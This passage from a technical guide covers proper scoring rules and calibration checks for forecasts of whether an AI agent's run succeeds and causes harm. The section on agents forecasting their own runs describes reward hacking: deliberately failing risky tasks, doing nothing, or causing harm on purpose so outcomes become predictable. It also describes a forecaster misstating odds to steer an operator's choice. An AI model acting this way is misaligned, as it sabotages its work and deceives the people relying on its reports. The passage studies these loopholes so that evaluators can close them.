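Start with the Brier score, and write d for each gap q − y. The four forecasts sum to one and so do the four values of y, so the gaps sum to zero and d00 = −(d11 + d10 + d01). Squaring this and adding the other three squares gives

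Brier score = (d11 + d10)² + (d11 + d01)² + (d10 + d01)².

d11 + d10 is the error in the forecast of success, d11 + d01 is the error in the forecast of harm, and d10 + d01 is the error in the forecast that exactly one of the two happens. So the four-outcome Brier score is the sum of three squared errors, for success, harm and "exactly one". In the example above, the forecaster gave 0.7 to success, 0.2 to harm and 0.7 to exactly one. After a harmless success, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.09, which again add up to 0.22.

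Only the penalty for "exactly one" reflects the link between success and harm. The forecast probability of exactly one is qS + qH − 2·q11. If both marginals are correct, an error of δ in q11 therefore causes an error of 2δ in this probability and adds 4δ² to the expected score. For a product forecast, δ is the covariance between success and harm.

The log score splits in a different way. After a harmful success, for instance,

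−ln q11 = −ln qS − ln(q11 / qS).

The first part scores the forecast of success, and the second scores the conditional harm forecast. After a failure, the two parts use the probability of failure, 1 − qS, and the probability of harm given failure, q01 / (1 − qS). The log score is always a score for success plus a score for harm given the success or failure that occurred. For the forecast above, the log score of 0.51 is the sum of 0.36 for the success forecast and 0.15 for the conditional harm forecast.

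This split also gives the exact cost of ignoring the link. If a forecaster has both marginals right and multiplies them, the expected loss is the sum, over the four outcomes, of

p·ln(p / product of the true marginal probabilities).

This quantity is the mutual information between success and harm. It measures how much you learn about one from knowing the other, and it is zero only if they are independent.

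As harm becomes rarer, the Brier penalty for a product forecast shrinks faster than the log penalty. If harm in the running example were ten times rarer in both successful and failed runs, the Brier penalty would fall by a factor of 100, because it depends on a squared covariance. The log penalty would fall only by a factor of about ten.

### Scoring forecasters A and B

The table gives each forecaster's score for every outcome in the running example, with the expected score in the bottom row.

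| Outcome | True rate | Brier, A | Brier, B | Log, A | Log, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | 1.8% | 1.4447 | 1.4604 | 4.017 | 4.605 |
| Harmless success | 48.2% | 0.5167 | 0.5004 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Harmful failure | 0.2% | 1.4767 | 1.4604 | 6.215 | 4.605 |
| Harmless failure | 49.8% | 0.4847 | 0.5004 | 0.697 | 0.713 |
| *Expected score* | | 0.5193 | 0.5196 | 0.7837 | 0.7912 |

A has the better expected score under both rules, as strict propriety requires. The Brier gap is tiny, at 0.000256 (4 × 0.008²). Most of each forecaster's score comes from the roughly even odds of success on this task, which neither forecaster can change.

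B's Brier score minus A's is 0.0157 after a harmful success or a harmless failure, and −0.0163 after a harmless success or a harmful failure. The Brier comparison therefore depends only on how many runs had either success or harm but not both. Since 98% of runs are harmless, this is mostly a count of successes. In 1,000 harmless runs, A would score better if 491 succeeded, and B would if 493 did. Under the log score, each harmful run shifts the comparison far more than a harmless one, so it takes many fewer runs to distinguish the two forecasters.

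The log gap is 0.0075, which is the mutual information between success and harm. About 0.0026 of it comes from successes, where B gives a 2% chance of harm instead of 3.6%, and about 0.0048 comes from failures, where B gives 2% instead of 0.4%. Nearly two thirds of A's advantage therefore comes from its lower harm forecast on failed runs. An evaluator who mainly cares about harmful successes should also score the harm forecast on successful runs alone.

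A and B state the same marginals, so scoring success and harm separately would give them identical scores on every run. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) describes the same limit for forecasts of several numerical quantities. A combination of marginal scores can identify the true marginals, but identifying the dependence between the quantities requires another score, based on the copula (a function that describes how the quantities move together, whatever their marginals).

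A joint score has the opposite limitation, since a better total does not show whether the forecaster had better marginals or a better account of the dependence. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) notes this problem and proposes reporting a pair of scores and comparing the marginals first.

The log split works similarly for an agent's four outcomes. Forecaster C, for example, states a 60% chance of success on this task but has the right probability of harm given success and given failure. C's expected log loss is 0.020, all of it in the score for success. The Brier parts don't isolate the error this way, because C's error about success also moves the forecast for "exactly one" from 48.4% to 58%. This adds 0.0092 to the expected penalty there, 36 times what B loses for getting the link wrong. An evaluator who reads the "exactly one" penalty as a measure of the link would wrongly conclude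 that C understands the link much less well than B does.

### The dispute over rare events

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In Jewson's example, an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always states 0% while another always states 25%. Jewson considers the 0% forecast a disaster, because every occurrence of the event refutes it, and the 25% forecast merely imprecise. Yet the 0% forecast has the lower expected squared penalty, 0.1 against 0.1125.

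The example generalises to any yes-or-no event with a true rate below one half. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) states that a forecast of zero for such an event gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true rate. This happens because zero is closer to the true rate. Harmful successes occur 1.8% of the time, so a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than any forecast above 3.6%. But for an operator deciding whether to check an agent's work, a forecast that leaks never happen is probably much more dangerous than a forecast of 4%.

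Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, defends the Brier score against Jewson's example. The score is still strictly proper, so neither forecast can have a better expected score than the true probability of 10%. It also ranks forecasts of a single event by their absolute distance from the true probability, so it prefers 0% to 25% because 0% is closer to 10%. Hoessly accepts that people may judge the two forecasts differently, particularly when the true probability is near zero or one. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of error matters. The Brier score measures absolute errors, whereas the log score is sensitive to ratios.

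The table shows the expected loss relative to an honest forecast for different stated probabilities of harmful success. In every case, the two failure probabilities are correct, and the probability of harmless success is adjusted so that all four sum to 1.

| Stated probability of harmful success | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00065 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.00064 | 0.076 |
| 1% | 0.00013 | 0.0026 |
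| 1.8% (true) | 0 | 0 |
| 3.6% | 0.00065 | 0.0059 |
| 4% | 0.00097 | 0.0081 |
| 10% | 0.0134 | 0.059 |

Under the Brier score, stating 10% is about 20 times as bad as stating 0.01%. Under the log score, stating 0.01% is worse.

The choice between the Brier and log scores can depend on the decisions the forecasts will inform. Suppose an operator checks a successful run whenever the stated risk of harm exceeds some threshold c, where a needless check counts as a loss of c and a missed harm as a loss of 1 − c. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish, who showed that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of such losses over all thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight. The log score gives each threshold a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Operators who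 worry about harmful successes will usually have thresholds of a few per cent, but thresholds below 5% make up only a twentieth of the Brier score's total weight.

Other arguments favour the log score. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, shows that it is the only score that is additive, strictly proper and dependent only on the probability given to what actually happened. The Brier score lacks the last property, called locality. After a harmless success, the forecasts (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) both score 0.51 under the log rule, but their Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.32. Whether locality is desirable is debatable, and Gneiting and Raftery mention that atmospheric scientists often want credit for a near miss. Metaculus says it chose log scores because they are more sensitive for probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where many of the events it most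 wants to forecast lie.

Serafini and colleagues recommend choosing a score to suit the purpose, and suggest the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths. By the same reasoning, the log score is the better main score for joint forecasts of success and harm. The Brier score is still useful alongside it, because no single run can dominate the average.

### Probabilities of zero

The log score's great weakness is that if a forecaster gives harmful success a probability of zero and it occurs, the score for that run is infinite, and so is the average over any set of runs that includes it. Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasting 99.9% instead of 99% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

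Some zeros are correct. An agent with no access to customer data cannot leak any, so a zero for that harm incurs no penalty. But forecasters also state zero when they mean "very unlikely", and language models that round their answers to whole percentages may do this often. Evaluators need a rule for scoring such zeros.

Evaluators usually set a floor, such as 0.01%, raise any lower probability to it, and shrink the other probabilities in proportion so that the four still sum to one. If an outcome forecast at zero then occurs, the log score is 9.2 instead of infinity. The score remains proper, because a forecaster whose true belief lies below the floor can do no better than the adjusted forecast. It is no longer strictly proper, because all forecasts below the floor get the same score.

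Blending every forecast with an even one (25% for each outcome) makes the score improper. Suppose the evaluator gives the forecaster's probabilities 99.6% of the weight and the even forecast 0.4%, which keeps every probability at 0.1% or above. A forecaster who believes that harmful failures have a 0.2% chance would get the best expected score by stating about 0.1%, because blending raises that to about 0.2%.

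The evaluator should fix the floor before seeing any outcomes, tell the forecasters what it is and apply it to all of them. If a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens, the log score for that run is 4.6 with a floor of 1% and 13.8 with a floor of 0.0001%. Over 1,000 runs, the choice between these floors changes the forecaster's average by 0.0092 for one such case. That is more than the expected gap between A and B, so an evaluator who chose the floor after seeing the outcomes could determine which forecaster scored better.

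The floor should also be well below the smallest probability that matters. In the running example, a floor of 1% would raise A's probability of harmful failure from 0.2% to 1%, the same as B's, and cut the expected gap between their scores from 0.0075 to 0.0027.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when some recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true ones. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of nearly risk-free runs as harmful successes, a forecaster who correctly states 0.01% for this event has an expected log score of about 0.18, while one who states 2% has 0.10. With the squared penalty, the figures are 0.0200 and 0.0196. Stating 2% is better under both scores because both reward forecasts of the recorded label, but the incentive is much stronger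 under the log score. A floor limits the damage from a wrong label without removing the incentive. Checking the flagged runs by hand, as described earlier, corrects the labels themselves.

### Putting unequal costs into the score

If an operator regards mistakes about harmful successes as worse than other mistakes and gives those outcomes more weight when they occur, for example by multiplying their log scores by ten, the score becomes improper. A forecaster who believes the true rates in the running example would then do best by stating a 15.5% chance of harmful success instead of 1.8%, because the best forecast for each outcome is proportional to its probability times its weight.

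The solution is to attach weights to forecasts of events instead of to the runs in which the events occur. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is proper, and multiplying a proper score by a positive constant does not change which forecast is best. So the evaluator can write the Brier score as

w11(q11 − y11)² + w10(q10 − y10)² + w01(q01 − y01)² + w00(q00 − y00)²

with any positive weights. The weight w11 applies to the forecast of harmful success on every run, whether or not one occurs. The expected loss from misreporting becomes the weighted sum of the squared errors, which is still zero only for the true probabilities. With w11 = 10 and the other weights at 1, the expected gap between A and B grows from 0.000256 to 0.000832.

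An evaluator can weight the log score similarly, because it splits into a success part and a conditional harm part. For example, the evaluator can multiply the harm part by ten on successful runs and leave it unchanged on failed runs. Reporting the true probabilities still gives the best expected score, because the true conditional probability of harm is still optimal within each group and the forecaster can choose the probability of success and the two conditional probabilities independently. With this weighting, the gap between A and B grows from 0.0075 to 0.031, and most of it comes from successful runs.

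The weights may depend on anything known before the run, such as whether the agent has access to a live publishing system. They must not depend on the forecast, since the forecaster could then reduce a weight by changing the stated probability. New formulas need their own proof that they are proper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that quadratic approximations of two weighted log scores are improper.

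If the operator knows which decision the forecast will inform, the loss from that decision can serve as the score. Suppose checking a successful run means a loss of 3 units and always finds any harm, while an undetected harm means a loss of 100. The operator should then check whenever the conditional harm forecast exceeds 3%, the threshold in the earlier example. Per successful run, the operator loses 3 units by following A's forecast and an average of 3.6 units, from undetected harm, by following B's. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 4% and 40% both lead to a check and so score the same. It also doesn't measure how well the forecast would serve operators with other thresholds. Jewson makes a similar distinction, and applies the objection to the Brier score only when users do not yet know what they will decide.

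### Scores from different sets of runs

A score depends on how predictable the outcomes are as well as on the forecaster's skill. Paleka and colleagues warn that Brier scores are therefore not comparable across base rates. For a yes-or-no event with base rate b, a forecaster who always states b has an expected squared penalty of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0196 for harm at 2%. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls this amount the uncertainty component. Poor calibration adds to it and telling risky cases from safe ones subtracts from it, and the forecaster controls only these two parts of the score.

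Hoessly's simulations show that comparing penalties across different outcomes or populations can be misleading. A model that overstated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points had a median penalty of 0.064, while a perfect model of who smokes had one of 0.168. About 7% of the people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Comparisons can mislead even when base rates match. In two simulated populations with an average risk of 50%, perfect forecasts had a penalty of 0.200 in one, while forecasts with substantial random errors had a penalty of 0.179 in the other, where individual risks were more spread out.

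The same thing happens with four outcomes. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on an easier task and causes harm in 2% of runs, independently of success. A forecaster whose only mistake is to state 80% for success has an expected Brier score of 0.23. Forecaster A, who states exactly the right probabilities on the harder task, has a worse expected score of 0.52. The log score has the same problem, because even its best possible expected value depends on the true rates.

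Averaging scores over a mixture of tasks can also distort comparisons between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even-chance questions gets an average penalty of about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on rare events but reduces the penalty on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, the better score. On a suite of agent tasks, a forecaster can similarly score well by predicting success while having no skill at predicting harm. Reporting the parts of each score separately avoids this problem.

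Rescaling scores does not make them comparable across questions. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduce the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* for ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasters. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always stating 50% gives 50% and perfect foresight gives 100%. But a forecaster who states 2% for harm on every run in the running example would get 86% without distinguishing between runs. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the conversion leaves rankings unchanged. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty to make different questions more comparable.

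Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters on exactly the same cases. To check whether a forecaster adds anything to the base rates, an evaluator can also score a simple reference forecast on the same runs, such as the four rates from an earlier batch, and subtract its score from the forecaster's. Subtraction keeps the score proper because the forecaster cannot influence the reference. Dividing by the reference's score, as weather forecasters do to get a "skill score", generally makes the result improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of hedging disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows.

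The reference forecast should not come from the other competitors. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a "parimutuel gambling score", in which each forecaster's winnings or losses depend on the others' bets. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters, because a forecaster can gain by departing from the average of the rest. Even with two forecasters, comparing each forecast against a common reference can mislead. In one of their examples, the true rate was 0.1%, the reference forecast was 0.5% and there were 10,000 observations. The score had a 33% chance of ranking a forecast of one third of the true rate above a forecast of the true rate, and less than a 0.01% chance of ranking them the other way round.

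## Scoring the harm forecast on successful runs only

An operator who is about to use an agent's finished work cares mainly about harm in runs that succeeded. Scoring the harm forecast on those runs alone is fair only if the forecast was specifically about successful runs.

### How selecting runs can penalise honesty

In the running example, forecasters A and B both correctly give harm an overall probability of 2%. Suppose an evaluator scores this forecast only on successful runs, where harm occurs 3.6% of the time. The expected log score per success is then 0.160 for a forecast of 2% and 0.155 for a forecast of 3.6% (lower is better). A forecaster who knows that only successes will count therefore gets a better score by overstating the overall risk.

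Scoring only the harmful runs is much worse. Evaluators do this whenever they investigate a set of incidents and look up only those runs' forecasts. Since 90% of harmful runs in the example are successes, a forecaster scored this way does best by reporting, for every run, a 90% chance of harmful success and a 10% chance of harmful failure. On harmful runs, this report has an expected log score of 0.33, against 4.24 for A, who stated the true rates. On all runs, its expected score is infinite, because it gives zero probability to the outcomes of 98% of them.

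*Forecaster's Dilemma* is named after this problem. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

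The paper also demonstrates the problem in a simulation. Each of 10,000 observations is the sum of a signal, with a variance of 1/3, and random noise, with a variance of 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and states the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster does not see the signal and always states the overall distribution. The "extremist" sees the signal but always adds 2.5 to it, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the observations. The table shows their average log scores on all observations and on those above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%.

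| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme observations. When the observations are more predictable, with a strong signal and weak noise, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme ones too. Harm that occurs in 2% of runs is probably hard to predict, so forecasts of it are likely to be vulnerable to this reversal.

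Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the bias with supermarket sales. If an item sold no units on a given day, its forecast must have been too high, since a forecast of average sales can't be below zero. For harmful runs the bias is reversed, and the forecasts look too low. Suppose half of all runs have a 3% risk of harm and half have a 1% risk, and a forecaster states the correct risk each time. The average forecast for the runs that turn out harmful is then only 2.5%, which looks like a serious failure to anyone who expects a good forecaster to foresee the harm. Grouping runs by their forecasts instead of their outcomes avoids the bias.

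### Why weighting by outcome fails

Dropping some outcomes is an extreme case of weighting scores by outcome, which makes the log score improper, as described earlier. The same problem affects every proper score. Let p be the true probability of an outcome y, w its weight and S(q, y) a proper score for the forecast q. The expected weighted score is

sum of p·w·S(q, y) = W × sum of (p·w / W)·S(q, y),

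where W is the sum of p·w over all outcomes. The sum on the right is the expected score in a world where each outcome has probability p·w / W. Since S is proper, the best report is p·w / W, which differs from p unless every possible outcome has the same weight. *Forecaster's Dilemma* credits this result to Gneiting and Ranjan.

With a weight of 1 for harmful runs and 0 for harmless ones, the formula gives the 90% and 10% report above. With a weight of 1 for successes and 0 for failures, the best joint forecast is 3.6% harmful success, 96.4% harmless success and 0% failure. Leaving failures out of the average has the same effect as scoring them zero, because the two averages differ by the same factor for every forecaster.

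### The conditional score

The evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring the conditional harm forecast, q11 / qS, instead of the overall harm forecast. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed a score of this kind for situations such as financial risk management, where large losses matter most. For an agent's four outcomes, the conditional score is

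- −ln(q11 / qS) after a harmful success
- −ln(q10 / qS) after a harmless success
- 0 after any failure.

This score is the harm part of the log score from the previous section, counted only when the run succeeds. Its expected value is the success rate times the expected log score for a yes-or-no forecast of harm among successes. A forecaster who cannot influence success therefore does best by stating the true probability of harm given success, which is 3.6% in the running example.

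The evaluator can apply the same method to harmful runs by scoring q11 / qH, the probability that a harmful run succeeds, which is 90% for A and 50% for B. This fairly tests the forecast of whether harm occurs in successful or failed runs, but it does not test the forecast of how likely harm is.

Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, prove that any proper score remains proper when applied this way, so an evaluator could use the Brier score instead. They also show that the method is limited because the score depends only on the ratio of q11 to q10. A forecaster who states a 0.36% chance of harmful success and a 9.64% chance of harmless success gets the same conditional score as A, despite putting the chance of success at 10% rather than A's 50%.

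The conditional score also needs its own rule for very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives success a probability of zero and the run succeeds, the conditional harm forecast, q11 / qS, is undefined. Raising small joint probabilities to a floor can also distort this ratio. Suppose a forecaster states a 0.1% chance of success and a 3.6% chance of harm given success, so that q11 is 0.0036%. A floor of 0.01% would raise the conditional harm forecast from 3.6% to about 9.4%. A better method is to ask for the conditional harm forecast directly and apply the floor to that.

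### The censored score

Diks and colleagues also proposed a censored score, which keeps the two kinds of success separate and merges the two kinds of failure. For an agent's run, it is

- −ln q11 after a harmful success
- −ln q10 after a harmless success
- −ln(1 − qS) after any failure.

This is the ordinary log score for three outcomes, so it is strictly proper for their probabilities. Holzmann and Klar show that it equals the conditional score plus the log score for the success forecast. The table gives both scores for A and B.

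| Outcome | True rate | Conditional, A | Conditional, B | Censored, A | Censored, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | 1.8% | 3.324 | 3.912 | 4.017 | 4.605 |
| Harmless success | 48.2% | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Any failure | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| *Expected score* | | 0.0775 | 0.0802 | 0.7707 | 0.7733 |

A leads by 0.0026 under both scores, which is the part of the full log score's gap that comes from successful runs.

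Two more forecasters show what each score leaves out. Forecaster C, from the previous section, states a 60% chance of success but has the right probabilities of harm given success and given failure. Forecaster D agrees with A about successes but gives harmless failure a probability of 30% and harmful failure 20%, which is a hundred times its true rate.

| Forecaster | Mistake | Conditional score | Censored score | Full log score |
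|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.0775 | 0.7707 | 0.7837 |
| B | Link between success and harm | 0.0802 | 0.7733 | 0.7912 |
| C | Success rate | 0.0775 | 0.7911 | 0.8041 |
| D | Harmful failures | 0.0775 | 0.7707 | 1.0269 |

A, C and D get the same conditional score. The censored score penalizes C's mistake but not D's. Whether D's mistake matters depends on the decision. Holzmann and Klar argue that if only one region of outcomes matters, a forecast that is good there is as useful as one that is good everywhere. For an operator choosing which successful runs to review, D is as useful as A. But an operator deciding whether to run the agent at all also needs to know the chance of harmful failure, and D's forecast could lead them to stop a useful project.

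The censored score can also give the success forecast more influence than the operator wants. It ranks C below B, although C is right about harm in successful runs and B is not. The evaluator can reweight the success and harm parts, as with the full log score, and the score stays proper. If the success part gets a tenth of its usual weight, the expected scores are 0.1468 for A, 0.1489 for C and 0.1495 for B, so C moves ahead of B.

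In the simulation from *Forecaster's Dilemma*, both scores put the perfect forecaster first again when the evaluator focused on values above 1.64. The censored scores were 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. These scores let an evaluator focus on one kind of outcome fairly, but they do not necessarily make two forecasters easier to tell apart.

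### When the agent forecasts its own run

Proper scoring assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper. An agent that forecasts its own run violates this assumption. This becomes a problem when the score affects the agent's behaviour, for example when developers use the score as a training reward.

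The conditional score is especially easy to exploit. Every failure scores zero, the best possible value, so an agent can get a perfect average by failing every run. Averaging over successes alone does not solve this, because the agent can still choose which runs succeed. Suppose the probability of harm given success is 7.1% on half the tasks and 0.1% on the other half, with equal success rates. An honest agent that tries its best on every task has an average log score of 0.132 per success. If it deliberately fails the riskier tasks, its average falls to 0.008, although its forecasts are no better.

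The full joint scores have a similar weakness, because any outcome that the agent can guarantee is perfectly predictable. An agent could do nothing, forecast harmless failure with certainty and get a perfect score. It could also get a perfect score by causing harm on purpose and forecasting it with certainty. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the same danger in prediction markets, which may reward a company's employees for sabotaging a product if they can bet on whether it will be released. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the agent's forecasts are correct.

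Experiments on question answering show that training can produce this behaviour. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward was only the log or Brier score of that confidence, the model answered fewer than one question in 1,000 correctly on all four datasets. With a reward for correctness alone, it answered 95% of the easy questions in one mathematics dataset correctly. After training with exploitable rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

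Rewarding success as well as accurate confidence can remove the incentive to fail. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a correct answer and subtract the squared penalty for the stated confidence. If the chance of being correct is p and the model states it honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by trying to answer correctly. Doubling the squared penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On questions that hard, the model then does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

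Tan and colleagues tested both versions on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the squared penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |

As the formula predicts, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions. But the same reward barely changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset and reduced it almost to zero on another.

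Even the single penalty gives a success forecast at 0% the same reward as a failure forecast at 0%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, calls this a "safe failure" loophole and proposes a reward under which every correct answer earns more than any incorrect one. Hathidara also rewarded success alongside confidence, which may explain why the agent's success rate barely changed.

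These results cover correct and incorrect answers, not the four outcomes of a joint forecast. For those, a developer could reward the value of the outcome minus a constant λ times the Brier score. An honest agent's expected Brier score ranges from 0, when it is certain of the outcome, to 0.75, when all four are equally likely. The agent therefore cannot gain by giving up more than 0.75λ of expected value to make the outcome more predictable. A small λ limits this loss but may not remove the incentive.

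### When the forecast changes the operator's decision

A forecaster that does not carry out the task can still influence the outcome if the operator acts on its forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to choosing between two agents. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the operator will use whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better agent has only a 20% chance, the operator uses the worse one and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the false forecast, because the better agent never runs.

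Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores cannot prevent such manipulation in general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, some scores make the best report as close to honest as the evaluator likes. However, these scores are impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee that closeness, so joint forecasts of success and harm are harder to protect than forecasts of success alone.

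The simplest precaution is to separate the forecaster from both the agent and the decision. Kaddour and colleagues separated it from the agent by asking a second agent for the estimates. An evaluator can separate it from the decision by hiding the forecast from the agent and the operator until the run ends, but then nobody can use the forecast to prevent harm. When the operator needs to act on the forecasts, competition between forecasters may help. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that scoring several forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest removes their incentive to influence which action the operator chooses.

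Alternatively, the evaluator can remove the reward for predictability from the score. Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared error of the forecast itself from repeated runs. If a forecaster states a conditional harm probability f for n successful runs, and a share h of them cause harm, the estimate is

(h − f)² − h(1 − h) / (n − 1).

The second term corrects for random variation in h. If 36 of 1,000 successes cause harm, A's estimate is −0.00003 and B's is 0.00022. An honest forecaster's expected score is zero no matter how predictable the runs are, so making them more predictable doesn't improve it. The method needs at least two successful runs with the same forecast and the same true risk, and in practice far more when harm is rare.

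## Checking the four probabilities against observed frequencies

Scores can rank one forecaster above another, but they do not show which of a forecaster's four probabilities is wrong, or by how much. To find out, an evaluator compares the stated probabilities with how often each outcome happened. Research on agents offers little guidance on this comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, defines calibration for a single label, correct or incorrect. With four outcomes, "calibrated" can mean several things, and a forecaster can be calibrated in the weaker senses while its probabilities of harmful success are badly wrong.

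### Four kinds of calibration

Y is the outcome of a run, k is any one of the four outcomes, m is the outcome the forecaster considers most likely, and P is a frequency over many runs. The vertical bar means "among runs with this forecast".

| Kind | Requirement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average | average of q_k = P(Y = k), for every k | Opposite errors on different tasks |
| Top-outcome | P(Y = m \| q_m) = q_m | Any outcome that is never the most likely one |
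| Outcome-by-outcome | P(Y = k \| q_k) = q_k, for every k | Errors that depend on the other three probabilities |
| Full | P(Y = k \| q11, q10, q01, q00) = q_k, for every k | Whether the forecasts separate risky runs from safe ones |

Full calibration implies all the others, and outcome-by-outcome calibration implies average calibration. Top-outcome calibration implies none of the others, because a forecaster can have it without getting the averages right.

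The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in agents is a failure of average calibration. Passing a check of average calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate on individual tasks. Suppose harmful successes occur in 0.6% of runs on half the tasks and 3% of runs on the other half, and a forecaster swaps the two rates. Over 10,000 runs split evenly between the halves, the forecaster expects 180 harmful successes and about 180 occur, even though harmful successes are five times as common on the tasks it rated safer.

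### Why checking the most likely outcome is not enough

Machine-learning researchers often check only the outcome with the highest forecast probability. The highest of four probabilities is at least 25%, so this check ignores harmful success whenever its forecast probability is below 25%. In the running example, a forecaster could state 0% for harmful success, 48.2% for harmless success, 2% for harmful failure and 49.8% for harmless failure. This forecast implies that successful runs are always harmless. The forecaster still passes the check, because harmless failure, the outcome with the highest forecast probability, happens in 49.8% of runs, as forecast.

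Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give a similar example for a self-driving car. One image classifier assigns 90% to an empty road and 10% to a person, while another assigns 90% to an empty road and 10% to an animal. A check of only the top outcome treats these predictions as identical, though the car might need to respond differently.

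The check can also mislead about the outcomes it does cover, because it pools them. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, examined a network that sorts images into ten classes. When its confidence was between 50% and 60%, its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. But in that range it was right only about 20% of the time when it chose one class, and about 90% when it chose another. They propose a separate check for each class the network chooses. For an agent, this would separate forecasts of "60% harmless success" from forecasts of "60% harmless failure", but it would still leave out harmful success.

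### Errors that separate checks cannot find

Checking each outcome separately covers harmful success. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* points out that this does not guarantee that the forecast as a whole is calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-outcome forecaster who passes every separate check and is still miscalibrated. The same can happen with an agent's four outcomes. Suppose a forecaster uses the four forecasts below equally often. Each cell lists harmful success, harmless success, harmful failure and harmless failure, in that order.

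| Forecast | True rates | Harm given success, forecast | Harm given success, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 30%, 1%, 67% | 3%, 29%, 1%, 67% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| 2%, 60%, 1%, 37% | 1%, 61%, 1%, 37% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 6%, 30%, 1%, 63% | 5%, 31%, 1%, 63% | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| 6%, 60%, 1%, 33% | 7%, 59%, 1%, 33% | 9.1% | 10.6% |

Among runs with a 2% forecast of harmful success, the true rates are 3% and 1%, which average 2%. Among runs with a 6% forecast, the true rates are 5% and 7%, which average 6%. The errors for harmless success cancel too, and the two failure forecasts are exactly right. The forecaster would also pass separate checks on success, on harm, on whether exactly one of them occurred, and on the most likely outcome. The errors appear only when we compare runs that received the same four numbers.

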